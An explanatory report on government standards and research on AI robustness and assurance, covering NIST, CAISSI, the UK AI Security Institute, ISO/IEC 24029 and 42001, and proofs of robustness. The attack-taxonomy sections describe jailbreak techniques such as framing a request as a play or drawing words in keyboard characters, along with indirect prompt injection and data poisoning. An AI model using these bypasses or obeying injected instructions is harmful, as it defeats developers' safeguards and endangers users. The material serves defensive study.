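# Government standards and research programmes on AI robustness and assurance

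## What AI robustness and assurance mean, and which public bodies work on them

AI robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps performing as intended when its inputs or surroundings change. AI assurance is the work of gathering evidence that a system has the properties its maker claims, and presenting it to the people who rely on the system. Governments help write technical standards, run their own tests of AI models, oversee the firms that check AI systems, and fund research into how these systems fail. Most of this activity is recent. The British and American institutes that test the most capable models date from late 2023, and both have since changed their names and some of their duties.

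### Robustness, security, reliability and assurance

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI model to flag possible tumours in chest scans. The maker trained the model on images from one brand of scanner, and on that scanner it finds 94 of every 100 tumours. The model is reliable if it keeps doing so over time under the conditions the maker planned for, including the types of patients and scanners.

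Then the hospital buys a new scanner. A radiologist would have no trouble with its slightly sharper, darker images, but the model depends on how the old images looked and now finds only 80 of every 100 tumours. The model was reliable with the old scanner but is not robust to this change, which did not involve an attack.

Someone with access to the hospital's network could also alter an image so slightly that a radiologist sees no difference, but the model misses the tumour. This would be another failure of robustness, and also a security problem. Security means protecting a system and its data from people who want to corrupt, misuse or steal them. It covers some things that robustness does not. For example, a thief who copies the patient records has breached security even if every diagnosis stays correct.

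Accidents and attacks call for different tests. To learn how a diagnostic model copes with a new scanner, a hospital can run a few hundred scans with known diagnoses through it and count the errors. The error rate is a fair guide to how the model will do on the next patient. An attacker, however, searches for the one alteration that works, so a model may do well on thousands of random distortions and still fail on every image that a skilled person prepares. To test for this, someone has to play the attacker, and a good result holds only for the attacks that person tried.

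The hospital's purchasing manager cannot see any of this from outside. Before signing, the manager needs assurance, which means test results from several scanners, a report on attempted attacks, an account of the training data, and preferably a check by somebody the maker does not control. Without this evidence, the manager cannot tell whether the model is robust, even if it is. Detailed records of how the maker trains its staff do not make up for missing results from the new scanner.

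### From measurement to accreditation

For most products, buyers do not collect this evidence themselves. They rely on a chain of institutions:

- A measurement method fixes how to arrive at a number. For the scan model, it would settle which images to use, how many, and who decides the true diagnosis.
- A standard turns the method into a requirement, for example that the model may miss no more than three extra tumours per hundred on any scanner on a given list.
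- A test applies the method to a particular product.
- A certificate is a certifier's written statement that the product met the standard.
- An accreditor checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, because a certificate is worth no more than the body behind it.

Conformity assessment is the general term for checking something against stated requirements. Depending on the rules, the maker or an outside body may do it.

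For car safety in the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). By contrast, in September 2026 President Donald Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. As of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

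With AI, the trouble starts at the first link. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials and accredits laboratories in many fields. For AI it has no comparable stock of settled methods. In May 2026 NIST described its aim as the "establishment of a new measurement science" for AI, which is a fair sign that the science does not yet exist. Its guidance on one of the most important measurements, how much an AI model adds to what a person could do without it, is at the stage of a first public draft: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) came out on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal documents have used for AI in general since autumn 2026.)

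The second link is weaker than it looks because "standard" covers two kinds of document. Some standards govern an organisation's processes. The best known for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what records they keep. Other standards set a level of measured performance that the system itself must reach. The maker of the scan model could hold a valid certificate for its management process while the model misses one tumour in five on the new scanner, without anyone breaking a rule. Process standards are useful, and they are easier to write because they don't require an agreed way of measuring robustness, but they don't guarantee a buyer any level of performance.

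AI models are tested, but usually without a pass mark. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation platform. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it grades models in selected areas on data exclusive to the platform. Using data that developers have not seen should make it harder for a model to score well because the answers were in its training data. The grades compare models but do not certify that any of them is fit for a particular use, such as in a hospital.

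National bodies have begun to accredit the firms that certify companies' AI management. The United States has only a proposal for outside checks on developers of frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 House bill, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on their models' risks and retain an outside auditor. NIST's AI centre would certify the auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors would check compliance with the bill's transparency rules but would not certify that a model is robust.

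### The main public bodies and their powers

| Body | Role | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (US) | Develops measurement methods and guidelines; helps industry write standards | None over AI developers; its AI guidance is voluntary for companies |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (US, inside NIST) | Tests AI models for national security risks; writes guidance on testing and security | None over developers; works through voluntary agreements |
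| AI Security Institute, UK AISI | Tests advanced models; researches ways to reduce their risks | None over developers; access to models rests on their consent |
| EU AI Office (inside the European Commission) | Oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can fine developers |
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Publishes international standards, those on AI jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission | None; a standard binds only where a law or contract says so |
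| CEN-CENELEC and ETSI | Write European standards, some at the Commission's request | None of their own, but meeting a harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance with EU law |
| Defence and intelligence research agencies, such as DARPA (military) and IARPA (intelligence) in the US | Pay for research on attacks, defences and testing for military and intelligence users | None over developers beyond the terms of their contracts |

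Of these, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to open a model to inspection. In the United States, the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The director of the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, decides which models the scheme covers. NIST has a modest role, as the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is one of several officials whom the lead departments must consult when designing the scheme.

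### Names and mandates, 2023 to 2026

The British and American institutes both date from around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British one grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, formerly the Foundation Model Taskforce (Center for AI Safety, *National Institutions for AI Safety*). *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then science secretary, gave the new AI Safety Institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing. The science department kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and building up the UK's own AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute listed three functions: evaluating advanced systems before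 and after release, doing foundational safety research, and exchanging information. It had about two dozen researchers at the time.

The US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, had a similar purpose to the UK's. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said the two institutes would work "in lockstep". She looked forward to safety standards, tests for advanced models and wider sharing of information.

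Britain was the first to rename its institute, when Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better fitted a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, working with the interior ministry, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes the government as saying the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

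Much of the original remit survived. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle promised tests of models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and still allowed for risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff, and it lists among its current work alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) and control (limiting the harm a model can do if alignment fails). The 2025 change therefore seems to have narrowed the remit in one area and added to it in another, and looks like less of a break than the new name suggests. The institute's own website now places it in the science department, while UK government's *AI Security Institute* places it in the Cabinet Office.

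The American change of June 2025 went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained about "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI would still work on testing, by making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and coordinating with other agencies. It would also write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. Other duties on its list of six concerned competition between countries. The centre would compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system) in the adversaries' systems. Abroad, it would resist "burdensome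 and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and work for US dominance of international AI standards. Raimondo had spoken in 2023 of aligning policy across the globe, so the stated attitude to other governments had changed much more than the testing had.

NIST's consortium of outside organisations kept the old vocabulary for almost another year. NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and it brought together more than 280 organisations. Its original purpose, as The National reported, was to support "safe and trustworthy AI". On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. FedScoop read this as part of a continuing trend away from safety. The stated goals support that reading. The six task groups that NIST set up support it less well:

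- The AI TEVV Zero Draft group prepares early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. TEVV is the US government's shorthand for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The drafts then go to the private bodies that write standards.
- The Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group supports a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in a NIST programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI).
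- The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and decides which matter most.
- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group (BENGAL) works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack in the language models that intelligence analysts might use.
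- The AI Documentation Cards group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The Chemical and Biological Security group, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring AI's bearing on those risks.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members sign a research agreement and may describe their role publicly only in prescribed wording. This includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse them. NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

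CAISI's latest change of name brought no new duties. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI, and the timing suggests that the order was the reason. The six duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are the same as in 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the mention of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

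The reported shift of CAISSI officials towards the White House may be a more important change than any the list shows. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in that story feared that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. Both accounts of the new arrangement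 rely on unnamed sources.

The centre was poorly placed to resist in any case. It had lost two directors since April, ABC News reported, and NIST's head was serving as its acting director. It had also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, which prompted questions from Congress in August. It issued draft guidance on 24 November on how to test systems, but this does not replace published test results.

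CAISSI's duties and place in government are easy to change partly because Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop pointed out when the centre was still called CAISI. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to authorise it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

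## How attacks and failures are classified, and what can be proved about robustness

People who test AI systems or write standards for them need shared names for the ways these systems fail. NIST has supplied names for deliberate attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies the most studied attacks and describes the defences against each and their limits. Its six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the American and British AI institutes. NIST intended to update the document as new attacks and defences appeared, but in December 2026 its catalogue still listed the March 2025 edition.

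### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The taxonomy covers predictive AI, which sorts or scores its inputs (as the hospital's scan model does), and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. For both, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goals, access, and knowledge of the system.

Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security. An attacker may want to stop other people using the system (a breakdown of availability), to make it give wrong answers (a violation of integrity), or to learn something private about the model or its training data. Generative AI adds misuse, in which a user gets round the developer's restrictions on the model's output. The common names for attacks do not correspond exactly to these goals. Poisoning, for example, is a method that an attacker can use to ruin a model's overall accuracy, to cause one chosen error, or to open a way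 round a chatbot's restrictions.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | The input, and sometimes the model's answers or inner workings | According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the model while it is learning | Some of the training data, or the model itself | Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day |
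| Privacy attack | Draws out facts about the training data or the model | Often just the ability to send queries | Someone works out that a neighbour's record was in the training data for a model of a rare disease |
| Misuse | Gets restricted output from a generative model | Queries, or the model's parameters if the developer has released them | A user presents a forbidden request as a scene in a play, and the chatbot answers it |

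Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attacks are the most realistic, but testers use white-box attacks to test a system against a worst-case attacker. Keeping a model secret gives it limited protection, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, and an attacker can also develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one.

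Real attackers often use much cruder methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. A laboratory test that uses only mathematically optimised changes could miss such attacks.

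Language models have a weakness of their own because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. An outsider can hide an instruction in an email or web page that the model will read on a user's behalf. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the victim is often the user. For example, a malicious email might cause an assistant to forward the user's other mail to the attacker. The danger is greater when the model is an agent that can run code or use other tools. Government testers have begun to measure how often attackers can hijack agents this way.

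### Failures without an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues exclude unintended failures. A draft international standard, part 3 of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO, 2025), covers both unintended failures and attacks. Neural networks are the type of model behind nearly all current AI. The draft starts from a system's domain, the range of inputs and conditions its makers designed it for, and separates problems inside the domain from problems outside it.

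The draft's main example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter, a cheap microphone and rare technical words are all part of the domain, so a recogniser that copes with them has in-domain robustness. Austrian German is outside the domain. The makers never promised that the system would handle it, but a buyer in Salzburg would still want to know how well it does. The draft calls the ability to handle such inputs out-of-distribution robustness.

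A shift in the data can affect a system's performance even when every input is ordinary. Suppose the makers expected equal numbers of men and women, and the recogniser does better on one group than the other. If 80% of the actual speakers are men, its average performance will differ from the advertised figure. The hospital's new scanner is a larger shift, since it changes every image. Under the draft, testers would examine each such change separately where possible and then in meaningful combinations, because a system that copes with bad light and with rain may not cope with them together.

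### Robustness to small changes, defined

For small changes to an input, robustness has an exact definition. Let f be the model, x an input, and d a way of measuring the distance between two inputs. The model is robust at x within distance r if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

In words, no one can change the output by moving the input a distance of r or less. This is hard to establish because it must hold for every input within that distance. If each pixel in a million-pixel scan may only stay the same or become one step lighter or darker, the number of possible scans has about 477,000 digits. Testers can try only a tiny sample of these, so covering them all requires a proof.

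The definition also depends on how distance is measured, since a model can be robust by one measure but not by another. One option is to count the pixels that have changed, which suits attacks such as putting a sticker on a road sign. Another is to take the largest change to any one pixel. A third is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

ISO's draft calls the property stability. The definition compares a model's outputs with each other, not with the true answer, so a stable model can still be wrong. A model that reported "no tumour" for every scan would be perfectly stable but would miss every tumour.

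### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The series classifies methods for assessing a neural network's robustness as statistical, formal or empirical. ISO (2021) surveyed all three in part 1, a background technical report.

Formal methods try to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. An analysis can end with a proof, with a counterexample, or without an answer. Part 2, an international standard that ISO (2023) published in August 2023, applies these methods to four properties. Stability, the simplest, requires the output to stay the same across the region, while sensitivity allows it to vary within limits. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influenced the output, and reachability concerns whether a system that acts over time can end up in a given set of states, such as a car off the road. According to Vassilev and colleagues, early tools could verify only small networks.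 Later tools handle larger ones, but the method still requires a lot of computation and supports only some of the mathematical operations that models use.

Statistical methods run the network on samples and measure the results. Part 3, which covers these methods, is still listed by ISO as under development, and the vote of ISO members on the draft closed on 28 April 2026. In the December 2025 text, a tester can compare performance under normal and abnormal conditions, or make one specific change, such as swapping neighbouring letters in a sentence, and count how often the output changes. Other techniques estimate the probability of a rare failure. For attacks, the tester sets a maximum size of change and measures the share of inputs that the network then gets wrong. According to the draft, statistical methods cannot guarantee that no failure exists, but they can sample from the whole input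 space and find counterexamples.

Empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement, for example when engineers drive an automated car round a test track. None of the three parts is devoted to them.

The draft of Part 3 gives firmer rules for measuring robustness than for deciding how much is enough. Assessors must set a threshold before the test and justify it in writing, but the draft gives no figures. The hospital's model, which lost 14 points with the new scanner, would fail if the maker had set the limit at 3 points but count as robust if the maker had justified a limit of 15. A buyer who reads "assessed under ISO/IEC 24029-3" would also need to ask for the threshold.

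### A worked certificate: randomised smoothing

Defences that lack a proof have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues mention one team that got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs and another that defeated 13 published defences, and they call the design of defences "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". Only three defences against evasion have held up well. One is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers, but it gives no guarantee. The other two, formal verification and randomised smoothing, can yield a certificate, which here means a mathematical guarantee for a particular input, not a document from a certifier.

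Randomised smoothing replaces a single answer with a vote. The operator makes many copies of the scan, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer. The noise follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of s. From the votes, the operator works out a lower bound, pA, on the true probability of the winning answer, and an upper bound, pB, on that of the runner-up. The reported answer is then certain to stay the same for any change to the scan smaller than

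R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB)),

with R measured as straight-line distance. The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose s is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and "tumour" is the most common prediction, with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

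The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar scans overlap heavily, so a small change to the scan can shift the vote only by a limited amount. When an attacker moves the scan by a distance D, the winner's score z(pA) falls by at most D/s and the runner-up's score z(pB) rises by at most D/s. If D is 0.3, the winner still has at least 75% of the vote and the runner-up at most 25%. At 0.64, both could have 50%, so the guarantee ends at that distance.

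The certificate holds against any attacker, even one with full knowledge of the model and unlimited computing power, which no set of test attacks can guarantee. But the certified radius of 0.64 is small. In a scan of a million pixels, an attacker could reach it by changing one pixel by 0.64, or every pixel by 0.00064, which nobody would notice. If the new scanner makes each pixel 0.01 darker, the image moves a distance of 10, more than 15 times the certified radius, so the certificate would not help with the hospital's actual problem.

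The certificate also applies to only one scan at a time, and to the voting procedure, not the original model. The operator estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the bounds have a small chance of being wrong, which the operator chooses in advance. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to read, which lowers accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues note that the method works even for classifiers trained on large image collections, though it typically certifies only some of the test images.

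### Why the guarantee does not carry over easily to language models

Researchers can't add Gaussian noise to a sentence the way they can to an image, because text is made of separate characters and words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts as a pixel's brightness can.

The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning. Conversely, researchers got chatbots to answer a forbidden question by drawing its telltale word as a picture made of keyboard characters, which changed the text a lot but left the request the same. An attacker also does not need to stay close to any original text, so even a guarantee against ten altered characters would not stop someone who rewrites the whole prompt.

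The vote is also harder to take with a chatbot than with a scan model, which chooses from a short list of answers. A chatbot may word its reply differently every time, so someone must first decide which replies count as the same. A method called SmoothLLM adapts the idea by running a model on several randomly altered versions of a prompt and combining the results. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a possible defence, but warn that it multiplies the number of runs and may make the answers worse.

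### Vassilev's theorem on guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who led the work on the taxonomy, argues that no complete defence is possible. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In NIST's announcement the following month, he said the result means that however many guardrails a developer adds, some adversarial prompt can get past them.

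The proof, which Vassilev set out in full in a 2025 preprint, extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, by which no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. It treats all of a system's guardrails together as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. In the ideal case, prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. The argument runs as follows:

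1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". In effect, it means that x has no short description.
2. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a program that goes through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
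4. This program can be short. The only part that grows with n is the number n itself, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write down. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output a prompt that no program of that length can output. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the checker cannot confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt.

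Up to this point, the argument follows the computer scientist Gregory Chaitin's well-established 1974 version of Gödel's theorem. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy is much less secure. The statement that the checker cannot confirm concerns the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would produce it. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so a forbidden prompt is blocked even if the checker cannot confirm that statement about it. A policy of refusing every prompt would be useless, but no attacker could evade it. To rule out a filter that is both useful and perfect, the proof would need a premise about letting acceptable prompts through, and it has none.

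Vassilev also argues informally that useful filters should be expected to let some harmful requests through, because language is ambiguous. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the wording may not show which. This argument is plausible and fits the experience of people who attack chatbots for a living, but it is not part of the proof.

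Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. It has the same gap as the first, and another. A program can always produce a prompt by containing its full text, so a limit on prompt length also limits n. The search program, including the checker and the means of listing forbidden prompts, would therefore have to be short compared with the longest prompt allowed, and Vassilev does not show that it is. Even without the theorem, real systems have too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

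Two other preprints propose related limits. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for gatekeeping AI agents. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is about checking whole systems rather than prompts. Its main result is that no verifier of a sufficiently general AI can be at once infallible (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time). This formulation deals better with the filter that refuses everything, because a verifier that rejects every system is infallible and fast but not complete.

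Even if Vassilev's conclusion is correct, it establishes only that a bypass exists. The proof gives no method for finding one and no estimate of the effort required, so it applies equally to a bypass that an amateur could find in an afternoon and one that would take an intelligence agency a year. Vassilev advises developers to keep red teams (people who play the attacker) searching for new bypasses, update the guardrails as they find them, and design systems to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new bypass take more resources than attackers have. This advice is sound even without the theorem, since the 13 broken defences also suggest that developers should expect bypasses.

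## How AI standards are written, and what the main ones require

The two central documents on managing AI are the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. NIST staff wrote the framework after consulting the public. Experts from many countries negotiated ISO/IEC 42001, and national bodies voted on it. Only ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard in the strict sense. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) defines a standard as a document agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, and distinguishes it from the voluntary guidelines that NIST and other agencies produce.

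### How NIST writes a guideline

NIST often begins with a request for information, a list of questions that anyone may answer. One request, on the security of AI agents, drew about 400 replies, according to an update from NIST (2026). Concept papers, workshops and public drafts follow, and NIST opens each draft to comment for a fixed period. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the next edition of its taxonomy of attacks, which concentrates on attacks against agents, and gave the public until 18 December to comment. NIST allowed 90 days for comments on its draft on measuring uplift.

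The whole process can take a year and a half or more. NIST issued its request for information on the AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and released the final text on 26 January 2023. In between, it held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST's newer guidance on AI and cybersecurity has also taken more than a year. The concept paper came out in February 2025, and the final version was still to come in May 2026, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026).

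NIST staff decide which comments on a draft guideline to accept, and nobody votes on the guideline. The agency has published the comments on earlier drafts of the framework, so outsiders can see who asked for what. NIST pays its staff but not the commenters, and the finished guideline is free to read.

### How the international committee writes a standard

SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, develops international AI standards. It was set up in 2017, and its secretariat is provided by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that represents the United States in ISO. Its members are countries rather than companies. According to ISO, the committee had 31 participating members and 16 observers in December 2020, and had published six standards. ANSI's *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022)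 counted 52 national bodies as members, with as many as 250 people in virtual meetings. By April 2026 the committee had published 45 standards, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or partner organisation proposes a project | Participating members vote, and at least five must promise to supply experts |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group write the text, and the committee may circulate it for comment | The experts, by consensus |
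| Enquiry | National bodies consult companies, agencies and others at home | All full ISO members may vote, and the committee's participating members must |
| Approval | ISO circulates the final draft | National bodies vote yes or no within two months |
| Publication | ISO makes editorial corrections only | No vote |

Consensus here means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance, so it does not require unanimity. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes the enquiry stage if two-thirds of the participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions do not count. If 40 participating members and 10 other countries vote, 13 countries could block a draft that the other 37 support, and the committee would have to revise it.

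ISO committees choose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months from the start of a project to publication (ISO, 2020). The project starts only once members have approved the proposal, and it may be cancelled if it misses its deadlines. On the 24-month track, experts have 12 months to produce the draft for enquiry, which leaves 12 months for voting and revision. Quality Digest, in an account of ISO's work on quality standards, explained that the ballots are long because national bodies need time to consult their own members and, in some countries, to translate the text.

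Employers usually pay the experts who write ISO standards, and ISO does not. Most of these employers are companies, universities or public agencies. NIST sends staff to more than a dozen projects in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, including work on reliability, red-teaming and a common format for reporting AI incidents. But government agencies are only one of many groups that take part in the American system, and the United States has one vote.

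### Zero drafts: a bridge between the two routes

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project that links its own drafting process to international standards work. NIST writes a "zero draft" with comments from the public, then submits it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST's stated reasons are that people who work with AI want standards quickly and that good standards need kinds of expertise that rarely reach the committees. Both aims are hard to meet at once because wider consultation usually takes longer.

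NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered: public documentation of models and datasets, and testing (TEVV). The documentation draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026 and covers what developers should or could publish about their models and data. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST plans to send the final version to a standards body (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026). The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July. It will offer a general framework for planning tests rather than focus on particular methods, so it is unlikely to settle how to measure robustness.

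Zero drafts have not yet saved any time. NIST took almost 17 months after the launch to produce its first complete draft, while ISO's fastest track allows 18 months for a whole standard. According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, each text is meant to enter the formal process at an advanced stage. That could shorten the experts' drafting, but the ballots would take as long as before, and the committee could still rewrite the text.

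### What the NIST framework asks for

The framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, security and fairness, and treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable". It then divides the work of managing risk into four functions:

- Govern covers the whole organisation: its policies, who answers for what, and how staff learn their duties.
- Map means working out what a particular system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
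- Measure means testing the system for those risks and tracking the results.
- Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first, what to do about them, and whether to use the system at all.

These functions contain 72 subcategories, each a short statement of something the organisation should achieve. Under Measure 2.5, for example, the organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far its performance generalises beyond the conditions in which it was developed.

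For the hospital's scan model, good evidence would include the number of test scans, how doctors established the true diagnoses, and the detection rate on the original scanner, where the model found 94 of every 100 tumours. It would also document the model's limitation, either by giving the rate on the new scanner, 80 of every 100, or by stating that nobody had tested the model there. The framework leaves the organisation to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and NIST does not check that decision.

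NIST supplements the framework with a playbook of suggested actions and with profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or sector. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House directed NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST listed a revised framework among its forthcoming work in March 2026, but its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers the 2023 version, with a notice that a revision is in progress. The instruction does not mention the four functions or robustness, so those parts may change little. It shows that a government can easily alter a guideline its own agency wrote, whereas it would have to persuade other countries to change an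 ISO standard.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, train its staff, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, or specific safeguards. The organisation must compare its own measures with the list and justify any control it leaves out. Because these are requirements, an outside certifier can check whether an organisation meets them.

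One control, on verification and validation, requires the organisation to define and document how it checks its systems and to specify criteria for those checks. An auditor of the company that makes the scan model would ask for the test plan, the criteria for releasing a new version and the name of the person who approves releases. The auditor would then pick a recent release and look for records showing that staff had followed the plan.

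Suppose the maker's plan requires the model to find at least 75 of every 100 tumours on each scanner it supports. The model finds 80 on the new scanner and passes. If the plan had required 90, the model would have failed, but the maker could still have conformed to the standard by recording the failure and removing the new scanner from its list of supported equipment. In both cases the maker could also have done everything Measure 2.5 recommends, and so satisfied both documents while its model missed one tumour in five on the hospital's scanner.

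The documents still have some use. A maker that has to test how its model handles a change of scanner and record the result is less likely to sell the model without knowing about the problem, and a hospital that asks for the records can decide for itself.

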